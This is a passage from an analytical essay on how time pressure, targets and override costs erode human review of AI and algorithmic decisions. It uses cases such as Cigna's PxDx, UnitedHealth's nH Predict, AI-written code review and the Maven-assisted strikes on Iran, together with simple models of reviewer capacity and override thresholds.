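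Some wrong refusals come to light through appeals or outside records. A lender, for example, might learn from credit records that a refused applicant repaid someone else. But appeals reveal only the cases that somebody contests. The Dutch model flagged nearly 93,000 applications, which led to 3,700 formal objections, or about one for every 15 to 18 applications that officials cut or stopped. In the sample of 600 flagged childcare files, 67 parents objected or asked for a review, and 46 of them succeeded. That success rate may not hold for all flagged applications, because the office built the sample from equal numbers of each outcome, plus 100 recognised victims. Parents who object may also have stronger cases than those who don't. Still, so many challenges succeeded that some of the unchallenged decisions were probably wrong too.

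### Skill that fades

Reviewers who have all the evidence must still know how to interpret it. For example, a plumber's photographs won't help a claims reviewer who no longer knows what a burst pipe looks like.

The most discussed evidence that AI erodes such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. The system ran only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they had got used to it.

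The study compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

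This result is worrying, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison, and AI wasn't the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The detection rate fell by about 12 points at the centre where it was initially highest, at 39.7%, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of the decline at such centres could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

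The examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was also lower than the unaided rate before the doctors started using AI, although that difference could be chance. The doctors may have got worse, with the AI making up for only half of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, which would have lowered both rates. The study can't rule out either explanation.

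Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose their skill at spotting polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during AI-assisted colonoscopy, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. If the cause is a lapse in attention, the decline might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

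Other specialists are more optimistic. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the evidence "a reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. Both views could be partly right, since doctors might learn from the AI while it is running and still search less carefully when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues want to settle the matter with randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI.

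None of this covers people who start work after the tool arrives. The Polish doctors had built their skills over decades of unaided practice. Bader asks who will be the experienced decision-maker in five years if junior staff no longer do the work that develops judgement. A new claims reviewer who has only ever read the tool's summaries may never learn what to look for in a plumber's report.

### When the tool adds information

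A tool can also help reviewers notice things they would otherwise have missed. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The AI marks a spot on the screen, which raises *p* in the model because it leads the doctor to evidence they can assess for themselves.

Some of that gain may be illusory. If the doctors in the trials had grown used to AI, they may have done unusually badly without it, which would make the AI look better. In the Polish centres, doctors had a detection rate of 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterwards, the same doctors' rate was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it, so the AI seems to have raised detection only if the earlier rate is left out.

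Park lists several other ways AI can help managers. It can sort incoming cases so that managers don't have to screen everything, suggest options that would otherwise take a lot of searching to find, condense long documents, and let managers test how a decision would change under different assumptions. In any large organisation, someone has to do this sorting and condensing. The Dutch benefits office says it receives far too many applications to check them all by hand. It selected the largest claims for its comparison group, which is also a form of filtering.

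The fair comparison for an AI summary is with what reviewers actually read before they had the tool. A claims reviewer who used to skim the first three pages of a forty-page file would have missed a plumber's report on page six. A half-page summary that mentions the report would leave that reviewer better informed, especially if it linked to the page and the reviewer had time to open it.

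## Losing the time to check

Suppose the insurer has ten reviewers, each with six hours a day for checking claims, or 3,600 minutes in total. They can spend 12 minutes on each file if 300 arrive in a day, but only 72 seconds if 3,000 arrive.

Suppose also that a proper check, which includes reading the plumber's report on page six, takes 8 minutes. The team can then properly check at most 450 of the day's 3,000 files, or 15%. The insurer's policy may require a person to consider every claim, but if the reviewers divide their time equally, each file gets 72 seconds and none is properly checked.

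The table shows what happens as the volume rises, assuming the tool is wrong on 3% of files, reviewers check a random selection of files, and a proper check always catches a mistake.

| Files a day | Minutes available per file | Most the team can properly check | Wrong recommendations nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12 | 100% | 0 |
| 450 | 8 | 100% | 0 |
| 900 | 4 | 50% | about 14 |
| 3,000 | 1.2 | 15% | about 77 |

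Above 450 files, the share the team can check properly falls in inverse proportion to the volume, as *p* does for an overloaded superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The actual share is slightly below 15%, because signing the unchecked files also takes time. At five seconds a signature, the team has time for only about 423 proper checks.

The override rate also falls, from 3% at 300 files to 0.45% at 3,000, though the tool is no better. A manager who sees only that rate could easily conclude that the tool has improved.

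Reviewers can catch more mistakes by concentrating on risky files. If mistakes are three times as common among large claims, or among claims where the tool's confidence is low, 450 checks on those files would catch about 40 mistakes instead of 13 or 14. Reviewers would still miss about 50 mistakes a day, and the approach only works if the insurer knows which files are risky.

### Why the volume grows

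Before the insurer had a tool, its claims handlers might have spent forty minutes writing up each claim, which limited how many files reached reviewers. The tool writes up a claim in seconds at almost no cost, so the insurer can now afford to examine small claims that it used to pay without checking. Each of those claims adds another file for a reviewer to sign.

Managers then tend to set staffing by the new speed. If ten reviewers cleared 3,000 files a day last quarter, a manager planning next year's budget will probably treat 300 files a day per reviewer as normal, even though that figure includes files the reviewers signed without reading. A reviewer who insists on eight minutes a file gets through 45 a day and looks very slow.

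### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, adopted a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") more than a decade ago. It uses a list of tests and treatments, with the conditions for which Cigna accepts each one. If a claim's diagnosis isn't one of the accepted conditions for the test or treatment, the system marks the claim for refusal and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

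*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum (March 2023), reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor described signing fifty refusals at a time in ten seconds.

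At eight minutes a claim, the same refusals would have taken 40,000 hours to review, enough to occupy about 160 doctors for six hours a day. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which would be inefficient.

PxDx also led Cigna to refuse claims it would otherwise have paid. Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before refusing it could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Cigna estimated in a presentation that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than the cost of conventional review, so these refusals would save money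 only if doctors spent very little time on them. Cigna added the test. It also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden had bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. More time to check might have prevented the first doctor's mistake, but it evidently wasn't enough to keep the second doctor from repeating it.

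Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. ProPublica later reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of a congressional committee, had pointed out in a letter to the company that about 80% of appeals succeeded when Cigna had refused to authorise treatment in advance. That figure may not apply to PxDx refusals, which are a different kind of decision.

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving correctly coded claims, and that the review doesn't deprive anyone of care because it comes after treatment. It also denied that its doctors reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over the system, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors look at the procedure, the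 diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before agreeing to a refusal. It argues that they can do this quickly because the coverage policies already contain the medical evidence.

The dispute is partly about what the doctor is supposed to decide. Checking whether a code is on a list takes a moment, and a computer does it better than a doctor, but deciding whether a patient needed a test requires the patient's history. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna promised its members a decision about medical need but only checked the codes. If they are right, the doctors needed more than ten times as long as they spent on each case.

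In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims are for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in members' interests. The judge dismissed the main claim for unpaid benefits. By August 2026 only two of the six named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in which the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs file their argument for a class action by 29 October. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, so there may be no finding for some time on how long the doctors really spent. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

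PxDx is an imperfect example of an AI tool taking over decisions. It is a list of rules, and *Cigna's Answer to Plaintiffs' Third Amended Complaint* (2025) denies that it is even an "algorithm". The doctors' loss of real authority also did not go unnoticed, since a former executive who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. But doctors given the same 1.2 seconds with a much more capable tool would have just as little chance to disagree.

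### A software company that doubled its output

Less time per item may not always mean worse decisions, and software companies are one test case. Programmers normally submit each change to a shared codebase as a *pull request*, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it goes in. AI tools now write many of these changes, but the reviewers have no more hours than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. More people were submitting them too, so the total had grown 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers had grown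 only 1.5-fold. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review.

The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This roughly matches what the claims-desk calculation predicts for people with a fixed amount of time, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

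Yet the results didn't visibly get worse. The share of changes that developers *reverted*, or undid after they had gone in, fell slightly. He and his colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature within two weeks.

This is evidence against the simple view. Perhaps many of the old reviews had never caught much, or the AI reviewers caught what the humans would have. The company also kept up by letting more changes skip human review, not by making everyone review faster, and late in the period it approved some changes automatically. Changes that received a written human comment still moved slowly. In 2026 the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish, compared with 63 hours before the volume rose. If the changes that skipped human review were mostly simple, the reviewers may have saved their time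 for the ones that needed it.

But reverts are a narrow measure of quality. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. A security hole may sit unnoticed for years, and code that nobody understands may work well until somebody needs to alter it. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or the difficulty of maintaining the code. With fewer people reading each change, some problems may also take longer to find.

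The number of reverts can also grow while their share of all changes stays flat or falls. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold, but all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold, so the share fell. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that the AI had introduced.

Reviewers elsewhere seem to be similarly stretched. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The figure was 46% for changes with no detected AI use, so the extra work may also have reduced the attention given to human-written code. Part of the fall could reflect longer changes, since a reviewer who makes two comments on every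 change makes fewer per line as the changes grow. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes made jointly by a human and an AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little previous stake in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

The good news about reverts may not apply to the insurer, because a wrong refusal often produces no visible sign of error, such as the crash that bad code can cause.

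### A thousand targets in a day

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, decisions were much faster and had far worse consequences. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, supplied by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and reduce hours or days of planning to minutes, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the people who review the targets have an "exceedingly small" window to do so.

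The time available to check each target is hard to estimate because neither O'Connor nor Albergotti gives the number of reviewers. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds for the whole operation, but many people may have been checking targets at once. Ten reviewers working around the clock could have given each target about 14 minutes, while 500 could have given each one 12 hours. If two people had to check every target, those times would halve. Some of the checking also happened earlier, since Albergotti's sources describe a target list that the military had built up over decades and a further human review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The average time for Cigna, by contrast, came from the company's own documents.

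On that first day, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were responsible, but the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by late November.

Accounts of the cause differ. Albergotti's sources, who are former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame human analysts. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the two in one compound in 2013, but separated by a fence in 2016, with the school having its own entrance. Apparently nobody updated the target list. On this account, AI might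 even have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new images, and a simple internet search would have found the school.

A Bloomberg investigation in September gave AI a larger role. According to Erfan's summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's review blamed old intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may be unable to keep up.

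These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because it was on an old list, and a person could then have approved it without finding the mistake. Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision doesn't settle much, since the doctors at Cigna made the final decision too. The shortage of time may also have begun before the day of the strike. The New Arab's report indicates that several years earlier, analysts had been unable to keep all the target information up to date, which is also a shortage of reviewing capacity.

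Supporters of Maven say it makes strikes more accurate, but *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for that. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions caused many civilian deaths before AI arrived, and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies existing military practice. With another ten minutes, a reviewer at Minab might have compared the old photographs with new ones and seen the fence, but if the reviewer had only the old photographs, even another hour would probably have made no difference.

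## Losing the practical power to overrule

A reviewer can have the whole file and plenty of time, work out that the tool is wrong, and still sign its recommendation. Suppose an insurer's tool advises against paying a burst-pipe claim. The reviewer can agree with one click, but to pay the claim they have to fill in a form, write out their reasons and wait for a supervisor's approval. The override then appears in a monthly table of agreement rates. If the payment proves to be a mistake, the reviewer takes the blame, whereas nobody at the insurer has ever got into trouble for following the tool's mistaken advice.

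All reviewers still have the right to overrule the tool, and *p*, their chance of finding the correct answer, may be as high as ever, but that right has become harder to use.

### How sure a reviewer has to be

Let *q* now be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the tool is wrong about a claim. The reviewer loses *X* by wrongly overriding the tool and *Y* by wrongly following it. These are personal losses, such as a reprimand, a smaller bonus or a bad conscience.

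An override is mistaken with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*)*X*. Following the tool has an expected cost of *qY*. The reviewer does better to override only when *qY* is the larger of the two, which is when

*q* > *X*/(*X* + *Y*)

If the two losses, *X* and *Y*, are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the reviewer does whatever is more likely to be right. If *X* is nine times *Y*, the threshold is 90%. If a reviewer with a 90% threshold correctly judges that each of 100 refusals is 80% likely to be wrong, the reviewer signs them all, and about 80 claimants wrongly lose their money. Overriding all 100 would have led to about 20 mistakes.

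A reviewer needs to be more than 50% sure that the tool is wrong before overriding it when a mistaken override has worse consequences for the reviewer than a mistaken approval. Blame alone does not raise the threshold above 50%. A reviewer in a moral crumple zone, who takes the blame for the tool's errors, faces serious consequences for both kinds of mistake, and making both ten times worse leaves the threshold unchanged.

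Paperwork works differently because the reviewer must do it even when the override is right. Let *K* be the burden it adds. Suppose that a supervisor restores the tool's answer in a share *s* of overrides, and that the insurer then treats the reviewer as if they had followed the tool. The reviewer bears *K* every time but changes the outcome in only a share 1 − *s* of overrides, so the threshold becomes (*X* + *K*/(1 − *s*))/(*X* + *Y*). The table sets both *X* and *Y* at 10.

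| Cost of filing an override (*K*) | Share the supervisor reverses (*s*) | How sure the reviewer must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, even a reviewer who is certain the tool is wrong gains nothing by filing an override. The form has not become longer, but filing it usually has no effect.

When reviewers have a target for how often they agree with the tool, the strength of evidence they require to overrule it can change during the month. If the insurer tolerates five overrides per reviewer each month, a reviewer risks little with the first few but may lose a bonus over the sixth. A claimant whose file arrives on the 28th could then need a much stronger case to get an override than if the same file had arrived on the 2nd.

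Some of this friction can be useful, because people are often too sure of themselves, as the participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were. If reviewers who feel 80% sure are right only half the time, requiring 80% stated confidence is about right, and writing down a reason may expose a weak one. But an insurer that sets the threshold this way needs to know how overconfident its reviewers are. It also risks selecting for reviewers who don't mind paperwork, who may not have the best judgement.

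### A default that is costly to leave

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a fuller model of the same problem. It treats a recommendation as a default and assumes that the decision-maker faces a penalty for departing from it. In one example, a judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them on bail. The judge hears the defendant answer questions and the tool draws on a large database of past defendants, so each has information that the other lacks.

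The judge suffers a loss of *c*₁ for jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and *c*₂ for releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear in court. Either mistake brings an extra loss, Δ, if it went against the tool's advice. Without Δ, the judge releases a defendant when the probability of trouble is no more than *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), which is 50% if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1.

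Now set Δ at 8 for both kinds of mistake. The judge's threshold depends on the advice:

- If the tool recommends jail, the judge releases the defendant only when the probability of trouble is at most 1/(1 + 1 + 8), or 10%.
- If the tool recommends release, the judge jails the defendant only when that probability is above (1 + 8)/(1 + 1 + 8), or 90%.

The judge overrides the tool only when at least 90% sure that it is wrong, the same threshold as on the claims desk, because a mistaken override counts nine times as heavily against the judge as a mistaken approval. A judge who has taken the tool's advice into account and puts the risk anywhere between 10% and 90% will therefore do whatever the tool recommended. What the judge learns from listening to the case affects the outcome only if it pushes the estimate outside that range. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that the judge's private information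 is wasted and that decisions get worse.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why the extra loss might exist. One is institutional, since an override may trigger an audit or a public backlash. The other is psychological, since people tend to feel a loss from some reference point more keenly than an equal gain, and the recommendation may become that reference point. If so, reviewers could remain reluctant to override even after an organisation scrapped its forms and targets. McLaughlin and Spiess cite some evidence from real courts in work by Albright (2023), which isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that they changed how judges weighed risks.

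The proposed remedies change the tool's advice. If overruling a "jail" recommendation has especially bad consequences for judges, the tool should recommend jail less often. It could also answer "don't know" in borderline cases, so that the judge learns the risk is middling and remains free to use their own information. If the tool gives risk scores, the designer could withhold them in those cases. This loses some useful information, but the gain from the judge's own judgement can outweigh the loss.

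All this assumes that the designer wants the judge's independent view. In the main model, the designer and the judge want the same outcomes, apart from the judge's extra loss. An organisation that benefits when staff follow the tool has little reason to make overriding easier, and may have made it difficult in the first place.

For doctors, some of the extra loss may come from fear of the law. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a doctor may order a test because they fear missing a diagnosis the tool had warned about. But Richard Anderson, chief executive of The Doctors Company, the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, argues in KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) that doctors may also be in legal jeopardy if they follow AI advice that departs from the accepted standard of care. That risk raises *Y*, and so lowers the threshold for overriding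 unusual advice. Anderson has seen almost no lawsuits over AI so far, so doctors have little experience to help them estimate either loss, and may be responding more to what they imagine a court would do.

### Targets for following nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, is accused of making its clinical staff follow an algorithm. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide the public health cover for older Americans. Many patients leaving hospital need nursing and daily therapy in a nursing home before they can go home. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days of this after a three-day hospital stay.

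*Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of investigations for the health news outlet STAT, describes a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of 6 million earlier patients, then predicts how long the patient will need to stay in care. Its maker, naviHealth, manages this kind of care for several insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020.

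At naviHealth, care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, run the tool, follow each patient's progress and can approve more days of a stay. Only a medical director, who is a doctor, can refuse an extension. According to UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. On paper, ending a stay is harder than extending one, because only a refusal needs a doctor.

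The performance targets, however, discouraged coordinators from extending stays beyond the tool's projections. Ross and Herman found from internal documents that in 2022 naviHealth told coordinators to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the total days that nH Predict had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. If the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be shorter than 101 days. A coordinator who extended one patient's stay by five days would miss the target unless others left earlier than projected.

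The target may have tightened less than it seems. The 2023 version included patients who soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home, so their unused days could offset another patient's extension. The 2022 document did not mention these short stays.

Even so, a 1% margin is tiny for one person's caseload. Suppose the predictions are right on average, but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of 5 days. The total for ten patients then has a standard deviation of about 16 days. A coordinator who kept every patient exactly as long as necessary would exceed 101 days about 47% of the time, and the older limit of 103 days about 42% of the time. Over 1,000 patients, the chance of missing the 1% target would still be about one in four. To meet it reliably, a coordinator would have to send some people home early.

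Former staff told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target was not the only reason. NaviHealth said that the 1% figure came from company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that missing it led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons.

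Managers also questioned whether coordinators who repeatedly asked for more days needed retraining. If a nursing home argued that a patient was not safe to leave, a training document told coordinators to reply that the tool had already compared the patient with similar people, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence that would justify a longer stay.

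A coordinator who pressed for an extension might also be refused. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical directors were refusing extra days for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one of these doctors wasn't necessarily reading everything the staff wrote. Under the override rule, such a coordinator faces a high *s* and has little reason to write the next request. A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the complaints and trains its doctors to read the whole file.

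NaviHealth also limited what coordinators could approve when a patient first asked for nursing-home care. Until November 2023, coordinators had to send requests from most permanent nursing-home residents to a medical director. According to one employee, medical directors almost always refused them. NaviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its refusal rates. It said the cases were complex, and that it dropped the rule after a review found that coordinators could handle more of them.

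Patients could appeal to an outside contractor, but winning did not always settle the matter. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, had two refusals overturned in July 2022. A third refusal came a few days after the second was overturned, and he lost that appeal. He went home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. One former coordinator said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. NaviHealth said a second refusal may follow because something has changed, such as a ramp being installed at the patient's home, or because it disagrees with the contractor.

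Lynch said her supervisor told her that too many of her patients were filing appeals. A coordinator could therefore look bad for extending stays or for having patients who appealed when their stays ended. The easiest way to satisfy both measures was to persuade patients to accept the predicted date.

Most of the former staff spoke anonymously, and unhappy former employees may not describe a company fairly. The documents are stronger evidence for the targets than for how managers enforced them. Several former staff thought nH Predict was useful, and one supported the aim of getting people home sooner, where they run less risk of infection. Nursing homes had also made money for decades by keeping some patients longer than necessary. An insurer that gave coordinators complete freedom might have paid for many days of care that patients didn't need.

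### Did the doctors still decide?

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only".

Even if a doctor sincerely applies Medicare's criteria to every case, the tool could still have much of the real authority. Coordinators assemble the records, decide whether to press for more days or recommend a refusal, and time their reviews around the predicted date. If the target discourages them from asking for more days, the doctor receives a weaker case for a longer stay than the coordinator could have made. The company's statement describes who signs the refusal, but the former staff complained mainly about what happened before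 the file reached the doctor.

In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict projected a 16.6-day stay for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". One case can't show how often naviHealth followed the prediction, but this one suggests that the 2022 and 2023 targets weren't the only reason payments ended close to the predicted date.

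*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority party's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes UnitedHealthcare's own figures for how often it refused requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients to different facilities.

| Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing (nursing homes) | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
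| Long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

The ninefold rise in refusals for nursing homes is weak evidence about nH Predict. These were refusals to admit patients, whereas the staff targets concerned how long patients stayed afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the tool did not make admission decisions, although one current and one former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth had used it to screen requests. Refusal rates also rose by 28 and 30 percentage points at the other two types of facility, where naviHealth says it does not use nH Predict. Something else must have raised those rates, and it may have affected nursing homes too.

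Humana, another large insurer, has used naviHealth since 2017, yet its refusal rate for nursing-home admissions was slightly lower in 2022 (6.3%) than in 2019 (7.1%). Hiring naviHealth evidently doesn't lead every insurer to refuse more admissions, though Humana relaxed some of its rules during the pandemic, which complicates the comparison. It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing nursing-home requests for UnitedHealthcare. The company says July 2019, while the subcommittee calls 2022 the first full year in which naviHealth did this work.

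The subcommittee's staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from three insurers, but they cite STAT's reporting for the targets. They suggest that companies applied much of the pressure informally, which would leave little trace in software or official messages. They found a related incentive at CVS, the third insurer. In a 2022 email exchange about sending fewer unnecessary cases to doctors, a manager implied that the process would be successful if doctors denied a high share of the cases they received. By that measure, each approval makes the referral look unnecessary.

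### The Lokken lawsuit

In November 2023, patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota (*Estate of Lokken*). Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a law firm's summary, reports their allegation that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. No court has accepted either figure. If the error rate comes from successful appeals, it may greatly overstate the rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The appeal rate also looks low beside the subcommittee's figure for all Medicare Advantage insurers. Patients contested just under 10% of refused requests for advance approval in 2022, though that is a different kind of refusal.

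The judge let part of the case proceed on 13 February 2025 (Clough, 2025, *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit*). Federal law blocked several of the claims, but the plaintiffs could still argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract. The company's policy documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the judge said the question was whether the company had kept to that.

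UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the inquiry at first to whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court refused, partly because splitting the inquiry would cause delay and duplicate work.

In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. The court reasoned that any change in incentives or discipline when the company began using nH Predict was directly relevant. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on whether the tool's designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and on how the company's internal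 AI Review Board oversaw it. The company does not have to produce the source code or underlying data.

Those personnel records could be a much better test of the former employees' account than interviews. If coordinators who missed the target because their patients were unusually ill kept their jobs and their pay, the target may have been as harmless as naviHealth says. If they lost either, the right to ask for more days gave coordinators much less power than it appeared to.

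The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict actually made coverage decisions. It also had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of everyone affected when the District Court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for that stage in May. In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits that would in effect change rates filed with a regulator. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the change and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence.

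## Deference when reviewers could have decided otherwise

Suppose the insurer fixes all of this. Its reviewers get the whole file, twelve minutes for each claim, and a "pay" button that works without a form or a supervisor. Some may still sign the refusal on the burst-pipe claim. One might skim the plumber's report for signs of the slow leak the tool mentioned, and stop at the word "corrosion". Another might not open the report, because the tool has been right all year.

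If many reviewers defer even when they could decide otherwise, restoring their information, time and authority won't be enough to make them the real decision-makers again. Company records can't easily show how common this is, because any deference at Cigna and naviHealth could also have come from time pressure or targets. Experiments are more useful here because researchers can remove those pressures and watch what people do.

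### Automation bias, persuasion and reasonable trust

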